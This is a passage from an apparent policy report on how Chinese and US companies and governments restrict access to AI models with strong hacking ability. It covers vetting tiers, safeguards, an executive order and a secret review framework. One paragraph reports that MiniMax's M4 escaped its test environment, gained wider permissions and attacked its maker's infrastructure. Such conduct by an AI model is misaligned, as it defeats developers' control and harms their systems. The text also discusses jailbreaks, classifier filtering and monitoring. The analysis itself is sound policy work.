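Suppose such a model finds 300 flaws in a Chinese company's office software, and its operator sends the maker the list on a Monday. The maker has until Wednesday to report them to the ministry. If its engineers fix ten a week, the last fix arrives 30 weeks later, and until then the ministry knows of unfixed flaws in software that offices are still using. A human team that found three flaws a month would not create such a backlog. If critics are right about the state's early access to flaws, bulk discovery makes that access much more valuable.

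However, an early report is most valuable when nobody else could find the flaw. Once several governments and companies have models that can search the same code, a Chinese agency might find most of the flaws with its own model, and a foreign defender whom the rules keep uninformed might do the same. Bulk discovery could therefore make the reporting duty less important to the state, even as it produces more reports.

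The rules are also unclear about who counts as having found a flaw when a model finds it. If a software company in Shanghai sends code to a foreign model through an API and the model finds a new flaw, the foreign provider then has a record of that flaw. Article 9 does not settle whether the company has "provided" it to an overseas organization. A cautious company would use a domestic model, or run an open-weight one on its own machines.

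### What companies began to withhold

Several Chinese developers announced their own restrictions in late 2026. MiniMax's comes closest to a rule about who may use offensive capability. The company launched M4 in early December, describing it as at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that MiniMax withheld some of M4's abilities from the public version and will provide them only to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions" under a separate arrangement.

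In tests that MiniMax disclosed, M4 found flaws and broke published encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It also chained flaws together to escape the closed environment it was running in, gain wider permissions on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its internal defenses as a result.

According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), an entry on a software listing site, the fuller version is a separate "Cyber edition", and the company plans to publish M4's weights after internal and outside safety evaluations. Those evaluations matter a great deal because MiniMax cannot stop people from retraining a downloaded copy to recover the reduced abilities. The company is more cautious with its research model. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that MiniMax offers neither weights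 nor API access for that model, though qualified researchers can ask for access by email.

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou known for its open-weight models, took a different approach. On December 3 it published a summary of a policy on "systemic risks", which it lists as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a report in a Chinese business daily, notes that DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework. The policy sorts each model into one of three tiers in each area of risk by comparing it with models that already exist. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the tiers:

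| Tier | Ability in the area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled channels | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
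| L3 | At least equal to those frontier models | Committee approval, and a recorded finding that the remaining risk is safely below DeepSeek's limit |

Before DeepSeek publishes any model's weights, it tests the model without the safeguards that surround its online service. This is sensible because people who download the model do not get those safeguards. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities if the risk is too high.

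A model's tier can change when other developers release models. If DeepSeek trained a model that matched the best closed models at attacking networks, it would start in L3. If a competitor then published the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's unchanged model would drop to L1. A reasonable argument for this is that a release adds little danger when people can already download something better. But it also lets the least cautious developer in the world lower the requirements for DeepSeek.

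DeepSeek's policy lets either everyone or no one download a model, and the published tiers include no class of vetted users. The company also makes this decision itself. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, legal and product, and invites outside experts when necessary. 刘 doubts that such commitments will always hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

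Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, applied its restriction earlier, during training. Dobler (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot filtered data on cyberattacks from the model's training material and deliberately kept the model below the frontier in that area. Unlike an account check, this restriction remains when the model is downloaded, although someone with suitable data could train some of the ability back in. It also applies to defenders, who cannot request a more capable version. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly announced restrictions against misuse too, but Ma gives no details.

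### The role of officials

No public evidence shows that officials ordered any of these measures. Ma mentions no order and quotes Liu Wei, an academic at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who calls the stricter disclosure rules "self-initiated". A state-run newspaper has reasons to present Chinese companies as responsible, but it would also have had reasons to credit the government with a new safety rule if there had been one. The article's approving tone is modest evidence that officials welcomed the measures.

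Officials may also have encouraged them. Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about export controls on AI models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington. The ministry was considering simple licenses for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones, whether closed or open. Companies that knew of those talks had a reason to show restraint before the government required it. Still, the talks concerned foreign access, took place months before the December announcements and, as far as the report shows, did not include MiniMax or DeepSeek. They suggest that the government was worried, but are only weak evidence that it asked for these particular steps.

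It is also unclear who counts as "compliant". The term could mean institutions that meet Chinese legal requirements on data and network security, or those that pass MiniMax's own checks. TrustList refers to "approved" institutions but does not identify who approves them. Institutions can seek access to the research model by email, which suggests that MiniMax makes at least some of these decisions itself. There are no published criteria that a Chinese university laboratory could use to check whether it qualifies, and no published guidance on what it could do if MiniMax turned it down.

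"Domestic" is much clearer, since it excludes any foreign laboratory, however trustworthy. The 2021 rules may explain the limit. An institution that uses the Cyber edition will probably find undisclosed flaws, and the rules forbid institutions in China from passing these to anyone abroad except the maker of the affected product.

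## The United States: access tiers run by AI companies

American AI companies began deciding which customers could get help with hacking before any law required them to. OpenAI opened its vetting scheme in February 2026, and in April Anthropic picked about 50 organizations to use its strongest model. The executive order on frontier models followed in June. The companies did not need a statute because an American business can generally choose its customers and set its terms.

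### What the hacking law leaves open

The main federal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who enter a computer without authorization, or who go beyond the access they have, and then take information or do damage. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the second offense to entering files or areas that are off limits to the person, which excludes misusing information they were allowed to reach. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

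The Act applies only once somebody has attacked a computer or tried to, and it does not restrict who may use a capable tool. Unlike China's Criminal Law, it has no general ban on supplying programs built for intrusion, although a supplier who deliberately helps with a break-in can be liable as an accomplice. A clerk with no security training who subscribes to a model that can write exploits would break the Act by using it to get into her former employer's server, but not by having the subscription or attacking her own laptop. The Act also does little about attackers abroad whom American police cannot arrest.

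The companies' own rules also depend on permission. OpenAI forbids its vetted customers to compromise a system "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", which is close to the wording of the Act. But OpenAI can apply its rule before an attack, by refusing the request or closing the account.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026 to give only selected defenders access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that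 build or maintain critical software also got access.

Participants could look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, and run penetration tests. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. They were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The announcement invited only open-source maintainers, who look after freely available software, to apply for access to the model.

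Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could block its most dangerous output. Within weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The announcement also advertised the product, but its main claim is supported by an outside test that month, in which AISI found a clear advance over earlier models.

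In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations to Project Glasswing, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. A flaw remains a risk until someone fixes it, and CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organizations expect attackers using AI to outpace patching in the near term.

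### One model under two names

At the time of the June expansion, Anthropic still maintained that it would not offer models of this class to the general public, because it lacked adequate safeguards. A week later it released one, Fable 5. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had become more confident in its safeguards.

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The system blocks risky cybersecurity or biology requests to Fable 5 and usually passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted Mythos 5 users get answers from the stronger model. Penn acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the cautious settings would also divert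 some legitimate security work.

Fable and Mythos have since reached version 5.2, after an interruption in June when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most advanced models offline. The two are nearly identical for most purposes. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

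This arrangement lets the public use a frontier model for almost everything else, but anyone who gets around Fable's safeguards has Mythos's abilities without vetting. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic says its testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests. This result is reassuring about the attacks Anthropic tried, but it doesn't rule out others.

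### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the pilot of the company's access scheme, which started two months before Glasswing. In April OpenAI added higher levels of verification, the highest of which unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic was limiting its model to a few dozen organizations, while OpenAI wanted to reach many defenders and screen out attackers.

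By May the scheme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for the flaw and offers defensive help instead. For a user with trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but it will not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then available only to some defenders of critical infrastructure, also writes the program to attack a live website. OpenAI trained this model mainly to refuse less, rather than to be better at hacking.

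In August OpenAI reorganized the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained for skill as well as permissiveness. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0% of the time and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied 1.5% of the time for the public and 2.0% for Blue users. Blue removes the automated filters around the model but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into it, so it hardly helps with this kind of work. The test measures willingness, so a model could score well with exploits that do not work.

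Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18 and have a paid account. OpenAI first requires the applicant to protect the account with a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. The applicant then goes through an identity check and waits for a decision.

Organizations follow a longer route, set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An administrator submits a form, and Persona, a company that checks identities, verifies the business. OpenAI then decides whether the organization gets access to Blue, Red, both or neither, based on its identity, the risks, the intended use and how much it could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Buying a larger contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, the extra abilities stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects.

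Approved customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell the access or build it into a product for their own customers unless they join a separate partner program.

GPT-6 Cyber, launched on November 5, requires another approval on top of Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI is starting with a small number of customers because of what the model could do in the wrong hands. By default, customers can reach it through the API only from approved internet addresses.

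### The tiers in late 2026

Anthropic adopted a similar design on October 6, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one level of access to three. Glasswing's members move into the highest level. The table lists OpenAI's current rules and those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches |
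| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations, by separate approval | Finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, attack tools, exploit development |
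| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

The tiers also apply to general-purpose models. The public and Blue users get GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that broke into AISI's hardened range, with its standard safeguards. Red organizations can get a version that refuses fewer requests but keeps some safeguards, so it is not quite the version AISI tested.

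Anthropic asks for more evidence at each level. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and can expect an answer in about two days. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw, and must attest to background checks on its staff. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, the top tier. Government officials also approved the first list of users for GPT-5.6.

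In July, Google DeepMind (2026) similarly limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria. Through its Fairwind Program, Google offers a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners (Google, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). They use it with CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, health care and telecommunications as examples of high-priority defenders.

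### Identity checks, filters and monitoring

An identity check helps investigators trace an attacker and makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Companies cannot use it to predict what an applicant who seems honest will do later. It also fails if a thief takes over an approved account, which is why the companies insist on security keys and short-lived passwords for software.

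Providers also sort requests by type, using automated filters called classifiers that read users' requests and the model's output. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's program, Anthropic blocks requests with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, for all users. It also blocks dual-use requests, such as exploiting a flaw, but can unblock them for verified users.

An attacker can split a break-in into requests that each look harmless, so the provider also has to watch what an account does over time. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, and people review some of the warnings from its automated systems. This gives customers less privacy. For example, a bank that searches its payment system for flaws using Mythos leaves a record of those flaws with Anthropic. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is building a version that keeps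 the data in the customer's own cloud storage.

### What it costs to catch one more attacker

Attackers are rare among users, so most of the people stopped by even a good filter are honest. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for help with security work, and 100 of them are attackers. A mild filter stops 90 of the attackers and wrongly refuses 2% of the 99,900 honest users, or 1,998 people, so about 96% of the people it stops are honest. A strict filter stops 99 attackers but refuses 10% of honest users, or 9,990 people. It stops nine more attackers than the mild filter and wrongly refuses 7,992 more honest users, or 888 for each additional attacker.

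That tradeoff might be justified if the extra attackers would have shut down hospitals and the honest users lose only an afternoon, but it is much less justified if some of those users were trying to stop an attack on a hospital.

An identity check can improve this trade-off. Suppose the provider uses the strict filter for the public but lifts it for verified users. Of the 9,990 honest people it would have refused, 8,000 get verified. Four attackers also get verified, using false papers, and about 1 of the other 96 gets past the filter. The provider now refuses 1,990 honest people and misses about 5 attackers, while the mild filter alone refused about as many honest people and missed 10. However, the four verified attackers face no filter, so the provider needs to monitor its verified users closely.

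Real error rates are harder to find. Forrester repeats Anthropic's figure that the safeguards divert fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but that figure covers both attackers and honest users, and includes requests about biology and chemistry. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

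### Who chooses the defenders

Under these schemes, a few private companies help decide whose networks get the best protection. Axios reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that security vendors were rushing to add frontier models to their products. It also noted that selective access lets AI companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely. Their safety reasons may be sincere, but each company has a financial interest in how many customers it judges trustworthy.

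Anthropic conceded part of this objection when it announced Glasswing. It called for help from governments and other companies, and suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such projects. It has since published detailed requirements, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still makes the decisions, apart from the government's role in the top tier.

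Large companies can get through the vetting more easily. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford the compliance work, while the open-source projects they depend on have no budget for it. He accepts that a head start for some defenders is useful, but warns that everyone else will have to cope when similar models become widely available.

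The companies have responded partly with funding. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in credits, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* lists local governments, infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers among those eligible. Credits lower the price but do not determine who gets access. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Volunteer maintainers also still need time to check and fix whatever the model reports.

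A better reply is to let people use what a model produces without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI are both helping security firms build their models into products in this way. A small hospital could benefit without passing vetting itself, but it would depend on its vendor, and vendors with direct access would gain an edge over their competitors.

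Independent researchers have less access than organizations. In August OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as open to approved individuals. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, though a few have Red access as exceptions. Anthropic has the same limit. A freelancer who reports flaws for rewards can use Defense Access to confirm that a flaw is real, but cannot get the tier for developing exploits. This is probably because a company can show certificates, managed devices and an officer who takes responsibility, which a person working alone usually cannot.

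Access also depends on an applicant's location. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that capabilities could leak to others, and the risk that someone could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it bars companies under majority Chinese ownership. A well-run bank could therefore be denied access because of its government's powers. Anthropic's June expansion reached more than fifteen countries, and the company says it is working with the US government to make more foreign organizations eligible. Most of the world's governments are still left out, and even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to ask for access to Mythos. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must also accept that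 American officials will help review its application.

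## The United States: government review before release

The federal government's main rule on frontier models came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department, but they didn't need permission to release the models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Less than seventeen months later, he ordered officials to set up a review of the most capable models before release.

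### How the policy reversed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organizations access. The White House cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. In early May, the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

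The drafters rejected an approval system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, although some officials publicly compared the planned review to an "FDA for AI". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing but would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days. Trump postponed the signing planned for May 21, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. The version he signed on June 2 reduced the limit to 30 days.

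### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark is a set of tests that measures how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and the framework is for dealing with developers whose models score highly.

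A model that scores above a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

This trigger is more directly related to the danger than the others described so far. Biden's order used computing power, which predicts hacking ability only roughly, and China's registration rules use a service's influence on public opinion. But a Chinese company can look up the 31 risks and the pass rates before it applies, while an American developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

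Under the framework, a developer can do three things with the government:

- find out whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help select "trusted partners", who get the model before other customers

Under the order, the partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate provision directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The provision mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Small organizations like these have trouble getting through the companies' own vetting.

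The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If Ostrel, the imaginary developer from earlier, plans to give its partners a model on October 1, the government could have it from September 1. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive use, so if that lasted six weeks, the public would get the model in mid-November.

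Under Section 3(c), the clause the administration cites most often, nothing in "this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use Section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. A White House official later described the order more broadly, as barring such requirements.

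The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. For example, a power company left off a list of trusted partners could not sue based on the order alone.

On the day of the signing, the White House wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, who called the order imperfect but a step in the right direction. He liked that it was voluntary but worried that it was vague about how officials will choose models for scrutiny.

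### GPT-5.6 and the word "voluntary"

Three weeks later, before the framework existed, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

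OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below Critical, the company's most dangerous class. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but fell short of Critical because it did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

The preview began on June 26. Selected organizations could use the model through the API and through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI did not name them, and accounts differ on who chose them. The company said publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only informed officials. But according to The Information, chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which would let officials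 veto each one.

Records that surfaced in the autumn tend to support the memo. The government has acknowledged sending AI companies 28 messages that identified partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, the day before the preview began.

During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI announced that night that it would launch the model publicly on July 9, so the restriction lasted 13 days. Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026), but he did not describe them.

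OpenAI complied but wrote publicly that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a broad release. Altman was more favourable in the television interview on launch day, saying that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

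The White House rejected the whole description. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an official says that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about a release "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI agreed that its own case was voluntary. Fortune (2026) notes that it contrasted its situation with that of Anthropic, whose models had gone offline under the export-control order of June 12. OpenAI could legally have gone ahead with the open launch it had planned, but it changed the plan because officials asked.

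### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. When reporters asked why outsiders could not see the final version, an official said that the administration does not "broadcast" things just because they are unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

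On August 4 the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Firms that were not invited learned about it from the press. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies review the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The government prefers to review versions that are nearly ready for release.

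Employees would also have only limited access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework restricts use inside the company as well as outside it. This would be unusual, because developers often use a new model internally long before they sell it, and many proposals for regulating AI overlook that period.

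The framework covers only closed models, although the executive order refers to AI models without that limit. Officials may want to examine a model that can break into hardened networks before Ostrel sells API access to it, but the framework would not cover the same model if Ostrel posted its weights for anyone to download, even though nobody could then withdraw it. The framework also excludes Chinese open-weight models, which Nolan describes as Washington's greatest worry. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not care about.

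Nolan reports that small developers of open models fear being left out of government review, because they think customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others think the exclusion helps companies that are trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether buyers find out which models officials have reviewed.

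The public was losing other information too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June *Wall Street Journal* story that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what AI models can do. The halt was either short or incomplete, because CAISI published a joint assessment with its British counterpart in July. Still, CAISI's reports were one of the few ways a hospital or a foreign government could learn from someone other than a model's seller how dangerous the model was.

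### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of power in the presidency, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. On September 1, it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what law supports it. It also sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided (*Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, 2026).

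A week later, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

The first release, in September, was 132 pages long, but officials had blacked out nearly all of the text. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in it beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, and the two sides reached an agreement about producing documents.

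On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite the September agreement. It did have to provide an index describing what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the entries:

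| Withheld record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24, 2026 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 |

In the index, the government justifies withholding the messages by saying that they derive from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Apparently, a company sends in a list of customers, and officials reply with the ones they have cleared. The practice also continued after the GPT-5.6 preview. That model was public from July 9, so a message about early access in September must concern a different model or version.

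The government has stronger grounds for keeping some records secret than others. A list of partners would show foreign intelligence services which companies to break into to get access to an unreleased model. It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret, including any that only explain how a developer applies or how long a review takes.

One of the exemptions the government claims, for national security, protects only properly classified information. This seems inconsistent with the White House official's defence of keeping the framework private in early August, which referred to unclassified material. Officials may have classified some of that material afterwards, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. By early November, no court was known to have ruled on whether the exemptions applied.

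### Is this de facto licensing?

Critics with very different politics think the United States now licenses frontier models without a licensing law. Three days into the GPT-5.6 preview, Timothy B. Lee drew that conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, complained to Nolan of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argued the point at length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, he asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

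Conner's argument can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The government has shown that it can take a frontier model off the market.
2. Developers therefore treat its requests as conditions they have to meet.
3. Through these requests, officials decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it.
4. **Thus:** the government is licensing frontier models in everything but name.

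The June 12 order against Anthropic is good evidence of the government's power. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but other developers are unlikely to ignore the precedent, because a company kept off the market for even a few weeks can lose a lot of business to its rivals.

Conner's claim about developers' motives is harder to establish. The timing supports it, since OpenAI gave up its open launch two weeks after the order, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before June 12, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. A company may also want government contracts or share the officials' worries about its model. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site for law firms' commentary, predicted that taking part might become almost mandatory anyway, because developers that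 stayed out would risk security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

Conner doesn't strictly need to prove that developers are afraid, because de facto licensing only means that they wait for permission no law requires, whatever their reasons. But their motive affects how long the system would last. A practice based on threats would survive one company losing patience, but one based on goodwill might not.

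The evidence of what officials decide is strongest for early users, because of Altman's memo and the 28 messages. It is fairly good for the release date. According to Smillie, OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, although the White House denied giving one. The evidence on standards is thin, because Altman's "many changes" might have been demands, suggestions or OpenAI's own ideas, and nobody has published a list of them.

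The administration replies that companies can refuse, which is legally correct. Just Security, a legal site, argues that the government could not lawfully impose a licensing scheme without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But this protects developers less than it seems to, because a developer that complies with a request has no order to challenge in court.

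The GPT-5.6 launch, at least, meets the definition of de facto licensing. No law required OpenAI to get permission, but it waited until officials were satisfied. The messages suggest that at least one later release involved a similar selection of users. The government does not license American AI in general, though, since the framework leaves out open models and probably most models below the frontier.

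If even one developer released a covered model without offering it for review and faced no consequences, that would considerably weaken the argument that review is not really voluntary. But outsiders would struggle to notice such a case, because the threshold is classified and the government does not publish a list of the models it has reviewed.

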